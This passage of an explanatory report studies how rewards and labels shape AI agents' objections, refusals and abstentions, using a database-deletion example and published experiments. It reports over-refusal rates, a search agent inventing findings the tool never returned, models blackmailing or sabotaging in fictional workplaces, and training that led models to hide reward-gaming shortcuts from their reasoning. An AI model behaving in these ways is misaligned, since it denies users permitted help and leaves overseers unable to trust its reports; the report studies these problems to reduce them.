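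Peng and colleagues had about 186,000 examples after dropping the messages that were still unclear. Some of the labels did not come purely from users, because the instructions for the second step allowed the grader to judge the response's quality itself when a message was unclear and to base the label on that judgment.

The labels run from 1 for rejection to 4 for clear satisfaction. The reward model learns to estimate the probability that a label y is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and adds these to give a score:

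$$R(x) = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 2.7. The method scores each response separately, so the developer needs only one response per conversation and doesn't need a rater to compare two.

Users' reactions were informative about quality in general. On the hardest level of RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model chooses correct content over attractive style, the larger WildReward model chose correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of the eight conventional reward models. WildReward also did better when the same amount of data came from ten times as many users. Using more users can average out individual quirks, but it can't remove a dislike of refusals that most users share.

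Peng and colleagues tested the refusal check by retraining the smaller model without it. RM-Bench includes sensitive prompts, for which a refusal should score higher, and normal prompts, for which a helpful answer should score higher. In the next table, a wrong choice on a normal prompt counts as a preference for refusing. D and T are the discrimination and threshold measures from the previous section, calculated from the published results.

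| Steps included | Prefers refusing, sensitive prompts | Prefers refusing, normal prompts | D | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra positive examples and refusal check | 90.4% | 28.0% | 3.2 | −0.6 |
| Extra positive examples only | 28.5% | 3.0% | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Refusal check only | 68.3% | 22.5% | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 39.7% | 4.5% | 2.6 | 1.7 |

The 572 corrections are only 0.3% of the data, but they raised the preference for correct refusals from 28.5% to 90.4%. Peng and colleagues conclude that a reward model's safety boundary is sensitive to small amounts of noise. The score for ordinary chat was nearly the same without the check (80.0%) as with it (79.3%), so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the problem.

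But the check also made the reward model prefer a refusal on 28% of normal prompts, up from 3%. It mostly lowered the threshold for refusing. Discrimination rose from 2.6 to 3.2 with the extra positive examples in the data but fell from 2.6 to 2.0 without them, so the evidence that the check taught the model which requests to refuse is weak.

A likely reason is the loose definition of a correct refusal. The grader was given only the user's request and the model's response, and a refusal counted as correct whenever the request was "harmful / sensitive", with self-harm among the examples. Refusing someone who asks how to support a friend who self-harms could therefore count as correct. The check also corrected for users' complaints about justified refusals but didn't look for needless refusals that users had accepted. In the invented example, it would address the 120 wrong labels but not the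 210.

The check would not help with `orders_old`. The engineer's request looks harmless, and the evidence against it is in a log that the grader wouldn't see. The grader would also class a warning as an ordinary answer, because it isn't a refusal, and would let the engineer's complaint stand. Peng and colleagues trained a small Llama model with WildReward, and its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. But those benchmarks covered mathematics, knowledge, following instructions and open-ended answers, not when to refuse.

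### Expert reviewers

An experienced database engineer who has no deadline and can read the logs is probably the best judge of the warning about `orders_old`. The engineer can also tell a useful warning from a vague one that happened to be right. But reviewing 1,000 objections at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, and some customers would not want an outsider to see their logs.

Experts also disagree. For a separate test set, two members of Peng and colleagues' team reviewed about 1,000 examples, looking for negative feedback that reflected personal preference rather than a poor response. They discarded any example that either reviewer flagged, which left 948. This makes a cleaner test, but a developer who did the same with objections might discard most of the borderline ones. It would be better to record the disagreement and have a third expert examine why it arose, since the reviewers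 may have made different assumptions about how much the agent knew.

If experts review only the objections that people rated down, they can identify the 120 justified ones but will never see the 210 unjustified ones that nobody complained about. Reviewing a random sample from both groups would let the developer estimate how often each error occurs.

### Outcomes and second thoughts

The outcome of an override doesn't depend on anyone's mood or on how a grader reads a rule. If the engineer deletes the table anyway and billing fails that night, the warning was probably justified, though it may have been justified even if billing keeps running.

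Suppose a certain pattern in the logs means there is a 2% chance that a program still needs the table. The agent should ask before deleting it, because 2% is well above the 0.17% at which asking became worthwhile in the previous section. If engineers override 100 such warnings, on average two deletions cause damage, so 98 of the warnings look like false alarms when judged individually. But at ten hours per repair and a minute per question, heeding all 100 would have saved about twenty hours of repairs for less than two hours of questions. Outcomes are therefore more useful for evaluating a large group of similar warnings than for labelling any one of them. They also arrive late, sometimes days after a developer like Cursor has retrained its agent.

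Another option is to ask the same person again later. An engineer who dismissed the warning at the end of a long day may reconsider the next morning, especially after seeing the billing errors. In the invented example, suppose this hindsight feedback cut the share of justified objections rated down from 40% to 15% and changed nothing else. The number of justified objections rated down would fall from 120 to 45, and the total number of wrong labels from 330 to 255.

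During the task, the model can only guess what the engineer would think on reflection, and the revised Model Spec forbids it from treating that guess as a decision. A developer who asks the engineer a week later learns what the engineer actually thinks.

That answer has biases too. People tend to judge a decision more harshly when they know that something went wrong afterward, which psychologists call outcome bias. An engineer who overrode a warning and broke billing also has a reason to say that the warning was unclear. And waiting a month probably won't change the verdict of someone who never learns that the customers got wrong invoices.

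A developer could reduce outcome bias by asking the engineer twice whether the agent should have spoken up. The engineer would first answer after seeing only the logs as they stood when the agent raised its warning. The developer would then reveal what happened to billing and ask again. If the answer changes from "no" to "yes", the change may be due to the result rather than to anything the agent could have known. The engineer may also have misread the logs the first time, in which case an expert should check them.

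### When the operator knows more

If the engineer has just moved billing to a new table and the agent had no way to find out, the warning and the override are both right. A developer who gives the whole episode a single label has to mark one of them wrong. Marking the warning wrong may teach the agent to disregard recent reads, and marking the override wrong may teach it to resist an engineer who knows more than it does.

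Using two labels avoids this. The first is for the objection and depends on what the agent could have known when it objected. The second is for what the agent did after the engineer replied. In this case, the right action was to delete the table.

Reviewers still have to decide what the agent "could have known". If the project's files included a note about the new billing system, a short search would have made the warning unnecessary, and the label should record that. If only the engineer knew about it, the remedy is to give the agent more context rather than mark the warning as wrong.

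OpenAI says it gives its models specific rules partly because they rarely know a user's full situation or what safeguards exist outside the model. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to follow an operator's unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, but to give less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows. A grader applying this standard would mark down an agent that demanded reasons for every odd but harmless instruction, but not one that asked about deleting a database table in daily use.

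### When the agent is heeded

If the engineer heeds the warning and keeps the table, billing never fails, and there may be no sign that the warning prevented anything. So outcomes are easiest to observe for the objections that people overrode, which are not a fair sample of all objections.

Suppose an agent raises 1,000 objections, 300 of them justified, and engineers heed 80% of the justified ones and 30% of the rest. They then override 60 justified objections and 490 unjustified ones. A developer who reviewed only the overridden objections, and judged each one correctly, would find that 11% were justified, although the true figure for all objections is 30%. The better engineers are at recognising justified objections, the worse the agent looks on this measure, and the figure would fall to zero if they heeded every justified objection.

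Sometimes people can still find out whether an objection was right. The table is still in the database, so the operator can check whether the billing program reads it that night. The operator could also delete the table from a test copy of the system and run billing there. A phone call to the supplier would settle whether the new bank details on the invoice were genuine. But if the agent talks someone out of sending an angry email, nobody can find out how the recipient would have reacted.

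For low-stakes actions that are easy to undo, an operator could override a random sample of warnings and see what happens. Random selection would remove the bias that comes from engineers choosing which warnings to override. Irreversible deletions shouldn't be tested this way, so for the most serious warnings the label has to come from experts or a simulation.

### Should the operator have the last word?

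There is a good case for accepting the operator's verdict. The operator usually knows more about the business, has authority over the work and answers for the result. Otherwise, the developer would most likely have to decide, and its judgment would reach every customer through the next model. OpenAI similarly worries that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society would leave the company "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Accepting the operator's verdict may also be safer, because a model that learns from thousands of examples in which it was right and the operator was wrong might become less willing to accept an override, which the new oversight principle is supposed to prevent.

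The argument against treating an override as proof that the objection was wrong is that operators often override warnings for other reasons. An engineer who tells an agent to delete a table despite its warning that the table is in use may be in a hurry, or may accept the warning and want the table deleted anyway. Labeling the objection wrong in both cases trains the agent to predict what the operator will tolerate, which is how sycophancy develops. Some operators also want things that an agent should refuse, and their disapproval is not evidence that the refusal was wrong.

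Much of this disagreement disappears if the operator's authority over the action is kept separate from the label on the objection. Within the developer's safety rules, the engineer decides whether to delete `orders_old`. The engineer can also reasonably decide how often the agent should interrupt, because interruptions take up the engineer's time, and that preference should affect the agent's threshold for objecting. But the engineer's preference can't change whether the billing program reads the table, so the agent's reading of the logs should be labeled by checking the logs. On matters of taste, such as how to name a variable, there may be no fact beyond what the operator wants, and then the operator's verdict is the right label.

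The operator's preference should count for less when other people bear the risk. An engineer can reasonably prefer losing a test database to answering another question. If the engineer applied the same preference to the live billing table, customers would bear the loss, though they never saw the warning and had no chance to rate it.

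## Which training methods reward correct objections?

A developer with reliable labels still has to decide what reward to give each kind of objection and compliance. These rewards determine how sure the agent should be before it objects, and whether it benefits from looking for evidence first. The training experiments below mostly used chat models, but some used search agents, a simulated robot or agents in fictional workplaces.

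### When objecting pays

Let a correct objection earn a and a wrong one cost b. Let wrong compliance cost c and right compliance earn d. If p is the agent's probability that something is wrong with the instruction, objecting earns pa − (1 − p)b on average and complying earns (1 − p)d − pc. Objecting earns more when

$$p > \frac{b+d}{a+b+c+d}$$

provided that a + c is positive. With a, b and d at 1 and c at 3, the threshold is 2/6, or one third. The 0.17% threshold for asking about a database table, calculated earlier, follows the same rule, with a and d at 0, b at one minute and c at 600.

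If people dislike even correct objections (a = −0.5) and wrong compliance goes unpenalized because nobody notices it (c = 0), then a + c is negative, and objecting earns less reward than complying even when the agent is certain that billing still reads `orders_old`. The developer could fix this by raising c to 4.5, which brings the threshold back to one third even if people still dislike warnings, because only the sum of a and c matters. The agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues proposed works in a similar way.

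But a penalty for wrong compliance does nothing when raters overlook the mistake. They may even take it for right compliance, in which case it earns d. With the original payoffs of 1, 1, 3 and 1, this is what happens to the threshold:

| Share of wrong compliance that raters notice | Average cost of wrong compliance | Threshold for objecting |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 33% |
| Half | 1 | 50% |
| One case in ten | −0.6 | 83% |
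| None | −1 | Objecting never pays |

The payoffs also affect whether reading the logs is worthwhile. Suppose the agent knows only that one old table in ten is still in use. If it deletes every table without looking, it earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 per table. If it reads the logs and always responds correctly, it earns 1, which is 0.4 more. When a is −0.5 and c is 0, the agent earns 0.9 whether it reads the logs or not, because deleting is the better choice whether or not the table is in use. Training then doesn't reward it for learning to tell the cases apart.

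Training doesn't make an agent maximise reward perfectly, but the formulas from the section on ratings show how far these rewards would move it. For the live table, objecting earns a + c = 4 more than complying. For the unused copy, complying earns b + d = 2 more than objecting. Suppose an agent already reads the logs and objects 60% of the time when the table is live and 10% of the time when it is an unused copy. Training at β = 0.5 would raise its rate of justified objections to 92% and lower its rate of needless ones to 4%.

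### Written rules as rewards

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe an early attempt at OpenAI to set such rewards by written rules. The method works in four steps:

1. An automated moderation model helps sort requests into those the chatbot should carry out, those it should refuse briefly and those, such as requests for self-harm methods, that it should decline with empathy.
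2. A grader model answers yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it apologises, criticises the user or complies with any part of the request.
3. Rules rank the possible combinations of answers. If the chatbot should refuse, a short apology and refusal ranks highest, a judgmental refusal ranks lower and compliance ranks last. If it should comply, a refusal ranks last.
4. A simple formula turns the grader's answers into a score and adds it to the ordinary reward for helpfulness.

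The formula is

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where φᵢ is usually the grader's probability that a statement about the response is true, and wᵢ is that statement's weight. The researchers chose the weights so that the total reward would rank model-written responses in the order the rules required. People labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions.

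Mu and colleagues compared three chatbots. One trained on helpfulness ratings alone, one also on people's safety ratings, and one on the helpfulness ratings and the rules. The first two columns of figures come from human reviewers, and the last two from automated grading of public prompts:

| Training | No forbidden content, all requests | Harmless requests not refused | No forbidden content, unsafe public requests | Harmless public requests not refused |
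|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% | 99.5% |
| With people's safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% | 99.5% |

Mu and colleagues prefer the rules because they give the best balance of the two rates, but the best balance doesn't imply the best discrimination. On the public prompts, D is about 6.1 for helpfulness alone, 9.4 with people's ratings and 8.5 with the rules. Both kinds of safety training seem to have improved discrimination, but the ranking of their D values is unreliable because an over-refusal rate of 0.5% is one prompt out of 198. The two kinds differ most clearly in the threshold, with T at −1.6 for people's ratings and 1.1 for the rules.

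The chatbot trained on people's ratings did even worse at first. After its first training run, it refused every harmless request in the evaluation and got a perfect safety score. The raters had followed detailed instructions, but the data contained too few low-rated refusals of harmless requests, so the reward model never learned the payoff b. The researchers had to repair the data before they could make the comparison above. As with WildReward, a gap in the refusal labels had a disproportionately large effect.

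Mu and colleagues also varied the proportion of requests that the model should refuse, and safety and over-refusal rose and fell together. But training with larger graders reduced over-refusals while safety stayed about the same. The largest grader answered 94% of its yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 44% for the smallest.

A developer could write similar rules for a coding agent, such as "the warning names the program that reads the table". But scoring a response with these rules requires knowing whether the case calls for an objection. In OpenAI's experiment, that was usually clear from the request, whereas for `orders_old` it would have to be determined from the logs.

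OpenAI later moved to what it calls safe completions, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. This approach scores the response itself instead of training the model to decide whether a request deserves a refusal. The model should give as much help as it can without including anything unsafe. OpenAI reported that the change made its models safer and more helpful, especially on dual-use requests, where general information may be fine but detailed instructions are not.

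This method suits requests with separable parts, such as an instruction to remove twelve old tables when only one is still in use. It would help less with a single deletion, because whether that deletion is safe depends on facts outside the response. The model should also be rewarded only if it tells the user what it left out, since people in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues were happiest with partial answers that omitted this information.

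### Training on both databases

One way to make the agent use the logs is to train it on pairs of cases that differ only in their logs, like the live table and the unused copy. If a correct response earns 1 point, deleting the live table loses 3, and objecting to deleting the unused copy loses 1, an agent that always objects averages 0 over the pair and one that always deletes averages −1. An agent that reads the logs and responds correctly averages 1.

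Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, built pairs like this to test search agents, which answer questions by looking things up. They gave each agent 557 questions twice, once with a full collection of Wikipedia passages and once with the passages containing the answer removed. The search tool returned the same number of passages both times, so an agent could not detect the missing answer from a shorter list. A developer making training pairs would need similar care, because if the logs of live tables were always longer, the agent might learn to judge by length.

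Pairs also make problems look more common than they are. Half of the tables in the training data would be live, compared with perhaps one in ten in actual use. When the logs are missing or ambiguous, the trained agent may act as if the chance of a problem were 50%, which is above the threshold of one third, and ask about nearly everything. The developer could correct this by giving each unused copy nine times the weight of a live table, or by adding ambiguous cases in realistic proportions.

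Chandradevan and colleagues used their pairs only for testing, so their results don't show how much an agent would learn from training on those pairs. They do cite earlier work in which models learned to withhold an answer when the evidence was irrelevant, missing or misleading.

### Three hundred requests to reject

A model sometimes carries out a request that makes no sense even when it has the information needed to identify the problem. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models to write about differences between a drug under its brand name and the same drug under its generic name. Tylenol and acetaminophen are the same drug, for example, so explaining why one is safer than the other can only produce false information. The models could match such names almost perfectly, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama 3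 8B with 47.

Instructions alone helped the stronger models. When the prompt included permission to reject the request and a reminder to recall the facts, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 94% of requests and correctly explained why. Llama 3 8B also began to reject most requests, but usually without giving the right reason.

Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 illogical requests about common drugs, each with a clear rejection. They tested the models on cancer drugs that were not in the training data:

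| Model | Rejected before training | Rejected after training | Gave the correct reason after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 100% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30% | 99% | 70% |

The improvement also extended beyond drug names to illogical requests about singers, writers and places, such as requests that treated a writer and that writer's pseudonym as different people. The models' scores on ten general and medical benchmarks hardly changed.

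In the check for over-rejection, the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini carried out only 15 of 20 valid requests and Llama 3 8B only 12, and both rejected more requests than before training. Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that there was no over-rejection, partly because the models always explained that the request might be unrealistic. But a person whose realistic request was rejected still didn't get what they asked for. With only 20 requests, GPT-4o-mini's true rate of over-rejection could be anywhere from about 11% to 47%.

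Discrimination probably improved. Even if both models would have carried out all 20 valid requests before training, the assumption most favourable to the untrained versions, D would have risen from 1.8 to 6.3 for GPT-4o-mini and from 2.9 to 4.6 for Llama. These figures add half a case to each count to avoid zeros. The threshold also fell sharply, as one might expect when all 300 examples end in a rejection.

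Adding a second set of 300 valid requests might keep most of the benefit while reducing needless rejections. Each could be paired with an illogical request and ask the model to compare two drugs that really are different. The same list of drug names could be used to label both sets, so nobody would need to rate the responses, though few instructions to an agent can be checked this easily.

### Paying for "unknown"

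Some training rewards give an agent no reason to admit failure. The search agent Search-R1 was rewarded in training only for answers that exactly matched the expected one. Under such a reward, "unknown" earns no more than a wrong answer, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected reward.

A penalty for wrong answers can make "unknown" the better response when a model is unsure. If a correct answer scores 1, "unknown" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −w, answering has a higher expected score than "unknown" only when the probability of being right exceeds w/(1 + w). With no penalty, the model should always answer. If w is 1, it should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and if w is 3, only when it is more than 75% sure.

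Chandradevan and colleagues tested what agents do when the search tool reports that it found nothing reliable. On questions whose answers they had removed, Search-R1 answered "unknown" in under 1% of episodes and gave a wrong answer in about 94%. The tool's message only made it search more often before answering. In 72% of the episodes with wrong answers, its reasoning described a finding that the tool had not returned. In one case, it wrote "I found out that" after the tool had reported failure four times in a row.

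The reward is a plausible cause, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect because it didn't include a version of Search-R1 without that training. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 also abstained in only about 3% of episodes after the same message. They answered from memory instead and were right on 39% of the questions, compared with about 5% for Search-R1. So a missing passage is not always a good reason to say "unknown", and rewarding abstention on every such question would teach a knowledgeable model to withhold correct answers.

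Other agents responded well to the tool's message without retraining. For two Qwen models and Claude Haiku 4.5, abstention rose from 24% to 84% on average, and wrong answers fell from 65% to 11%. Instructing the agents to say "unknown" when they lacked supporting evidence raised abstention only to 32%, so better evidence helped them more than telling them to be careful. A warning attached to the usual passages, saying they might be unreliable, had almost no effect.

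That test assumed that the tool always detected its own failures. A simple detector based on search scores flagged only 16% of the unanswerable questions in one set and 37% in the other. A language model judge flagged 61% and 71%, but it also rejected the results for 28% and 36% of the answerable questions. Using such detectors therefore moves the choice of threshold from the agent to the tool.

A coding agent should similarly be able to report that a task is impossible, such as restoring a table when no backup exists. But a flat reward for saying so, whether or not it is true, would encourage giving up. Suppose a task has a 10% chance of being impossible, and the agent succeeds 30% of the time when it is possible. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, trying yields 0.27 on average. The agent would get more from a flat reward of 0.5 for reporting that the task is impossible, much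 as Composer once got more reward by asking questions than by attempting edits.

The developer can avoid this by deliberately including impossible tasks. Suppose "this cannot be done" scores 1 on those tasks and −1 on the rest. If a task has a 10% chance of being impossible, giving up scores an average of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the agent should try. It could still report a failed attempt honestly. The reward has to depend on a label that the agent can't influence, because otherwise the agent could earn it by making a task look impossible.

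### A robot that can refuse, ask or suggest

Most of these methods score two choices, but an agent can also ask a question or propose another way. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, built a simulation in which a robot receives commands of uncertain risk from a human partner. It can comply, refuse in one of four styles, ask for clarification or propose a safer alternative. Leaving out smaller terms for trust and the style of a refusal, its reward at each step is

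$$\begin{aligned} R ={}& w_{\text{task}}\,\text{progress} - w_{\text{safety}}\,\text{accident} - w_{\text{refuse}}\,\text{refusal} \\ &- w_{\text{clarify}}\,\text{question} + w_{\text{alt}}\,\text{alternative} + w_{\text{just}}\,\text{justified refusal} \end{aligned}$$

The reward function penalizes every refusal but adds a bonus if the refused command was risky. It penalizes every question, whether or not the question was needed, and rewards offering an alternative. The penalty for an accident has the largest weight, followed by the reward for progress.

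A robot that always complied had an accident on 70.2% of risky commands. Four trained versions kept the accident rate below 2% with the kinds of partner they had trained with, but the rate rose to between 8.3% and 11.4% with unfamiliar partners and conditions, including noisier information about risk. Under those conditions, the basic version also refused about twice as often, 27.9 times per episode instead of 14.2. The increase in both accidents and refusals suggests that it had become worse at telling risky commands from safe ones.

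Kuzmenko and Shvai also removed the options to ask and to propose an alternative. They measured the quality of refusals with an F1 score, which is high only if the robot refuses most of the commands it should and few of the others. The score fell from 0.81 to 0.46, and accidents rose from 1.7% to 5.0%. The robot refused about as often, 13.0 times per episode compared with 14.2 before, but it refused the wrong commands more often.

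This result follows partly from the simulation's assumption that a question always halves the uncertainty in the robot's estimate of risk. Real answers may be less useful. Still, an engineer who replies "I moved billing this morning" gives the agent the fact it needs, and an agent rewarded only for refusing or complying has no reason to ask.

A more serious problem is that the simulation's evaluation labels a refusal as justified if the true risk exceeds a threshold that shifts with the human partner's trust and mood. Whether the agent should refuse a given command can therefore depend on the partner's mood. This may be a realistic description of what people accept, but using it to train an agent's judgment of a database log would bring back the dependence on people's reactions that the labels were supposed to remove.

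Reward terms based on people's reactions also seem to have added little. When Kuzmenko and Shvai dropped the penalty for too much or too little trust, the robot had slightly fewer accidents and refused just as accurately. They had based their model of trust on ratings from 54 people, mostly young adults in Ukraine, who read about robots receiving dangerous commands. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their trust in robots that complied at 2.84 on average, and their trust in robots that refused with empathy or offered a safer alternative at more than 6.

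These ratings are far more favourable to refusals than those from the chatbot experiments, probably because the danger was obvious. In one scenario, a supervisor tells the robot to lift a crate heavier than its limit. So reactions can be positive when people see why the agent is objecting. But all ten scenarios were clearly risky, and the study did not measure how people would rate a robot that refused to lift an ordinary crate.

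### Teaching reasons as well as cases

Developers can't write a training example for every situation, so a method is most useful if its effects carry over to new ones. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested for this carry-over using fictional workplaces in which Claude Sonnet 4 could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The experiments measured the model's own misconduct rather than its objections to instructions, but they are relevant here because they compare training on correct behaviour with training on the reasons for it.

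The researchers began with about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test and in which the assistant behaved properly. Training on them reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new responses under added instructions to be honest, consider ethics and leave final decisions to people, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant also acted correctly in these responses, but it tended to explain why. Training on them reduced misconduct to about 3%.

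With nearly three times as much of this training text, the rate fell to about 1%. The researchers matched that with a quite different dataset, 28 times smaller than the enlarged one, of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Claude takes no action in these conversations and has no goal of its own at stake. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader automated audit than models trained on close copies of the test. Training on the copies lowered the test score without improving behavior much elsewhere, which is a risk for any developer who trains on the same kind of case used for testing.

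Most of the improvement came from the quality of the explanations. Before training, Claude reviewed each conversation against the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote the advice. The misconduct rate was 19% without this step and about 1% with it.

In another comparison relevant to people's ratings, Kutasov and colleagues chose training examples with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF, instead of a language model that checked whether the assistant had behaved properly. The result was even worse than 15%. They believe the preference model was a poor judge of proper behaviour in these situations. They also found that Anthropic's earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats, and that adding descriptions of tools to those chats made agents behave better, even though the assistant never needed to use the tools.

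For the database agent, a bare example would show only a warning about `orders_old`. A fuller one would explain that a read an hour ago suggests a program still depends on the table, that a deletion may be hard to undo and that a question takes the engineer a minute. The twin example would explain why these reasons don't apply to the unused copy. An advice example could have a junior engineer ask whether to question a manager's order to delete something. If the results for misconduct extend to objections, examples like these should help the agent handle tables, files and payments it has never seen.

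That condition is far from certain. A model can refuse to blackmail someone without knowing what a log contains, but to object well it must check the facts and accept that the operator may know more than it does. The reported misconduct rates also don't measure over-refusal. A model that learned many eloquent reasons for caution might also use them to object when the copy is unused, so the explanations need to include reasons for complying.

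### How the methods compare

| Method | Label needed | Wrong compliance | Over-refusal | Evidence of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based rewards | Whether the request calls for a refusal | Unsafe responses to unsafe public requests fell from 31% to 4% | Unchanged on public prompts, slightly higher in human review | New chat prompts |
| Safe completions | Whether the response is safe and helpful | Fewer unsafe responses, according to OpenAI | More help, according to OpenAI | Use in GPT-5 |
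| Paired examples | Which fact reverses the right response | Not measured in training | Not measured in training | Used by Chandradevan and colleagues only as a test |
| Examples of rejection | Whether the request is illogical | Fell from 88% to 0% and from 70% to 1% | Rose; the models rejected 5 and 8 of 20 valid requests | New drugs, singers, writers and places |
| Payment for "unknown" | Whether the agent could have found the answer | Near-constant wrong answers from Search-R1, which had no such payment | Likely to rise if giving up always pays | Not measured |
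| Robot reward | The true risk of each command | Accidents below 2% | Some needless refusals, more under stress | Accidents of 8–11% in new conditions |
| Reasons with cases | Whether the response fits written principles | Misconduct fell from 22% to 3% | Not reported | Advice to users improved agents' own conduct |

The percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. A developer can also combine the methods. Pairs make the agent's response depend on the evidence, explicit payoffs set the threshold for objecting, and explanations may help the agent apply both to new work. The table has more results on wrong compliance than on over-refusal, so it is harder to judge how much these methods hurt people with harmless requests than how much they help.

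### Penalising a concern can hide it

All of these methods need some penalty for needless objections. But if the agent is penalized for mentioning a problem, it may learn to stay silent about problems it has noticed. Google saw something similar when a penalty for shortcuts extended to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. A shortcut here is a way to earn the reward without properly doing the task.

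Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), reports figures from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggested shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

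If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The penalty would then have roughly quadrupled the shortcuts the model took silently, from 11 to 46, while reducing the ones it mentioned only from 89 to 80. A count of suspicious words would still have shown a large improvement. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the amount of suspicious language stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

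However, hiding the reasoning from the grader may not always prevent this. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on early results in toy settings, found that penalising something in a model's final answer could also remove it from the reasoning. Models penalised for admitting in the answer that they had cheated also stopped mentioning the cheating in their reasoning, even where it was relevant to the task.

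An engineer who rates down every warning applies the same kind of penalty to the agent's answers. The agent might then read the logs less carefully, or it might still notice that billing reads `orders_old` and delete the table without saying so. In the second case the operator loses the warning, and may also lose the evidence in the agent's reasoning that it had grounds for one. Neither experiment studied objections to instructions, so this is an inference from a related behaviour. But the operator wants to hear the agent's concerns, so hiding them would do harm even if the agent's actions stayed the same.

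A safer reward would penalize the agent for interrupting work rather than for raising a concern. A question that stops the work takes up the engineer's time and should be penalized when the logs gave no reason to ask. A line in the final summary, such as "nothing had read this table for a year", takes seconds to read and could carry no penalty. The agent could then mention a weak concern about a reversible deletion without losing reward. If the deletion can't be undone, a note afterwards is too late, so the agent should get a higher reward for asking first.

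The developer can also test whether the agent still acts on concerns it no longer states. Suppose the trained agent no longer mentions the logs in its reasoning or answers, but it backs up live tables before deleting them and deletes unused copies without a backup. The logs must still be affecting what it does. If it treats both kinds of table the same way, it has either stopped using the evidence or learned to act as though the evidence made no difference, and the developer may not be able to tell which from its reasoning.
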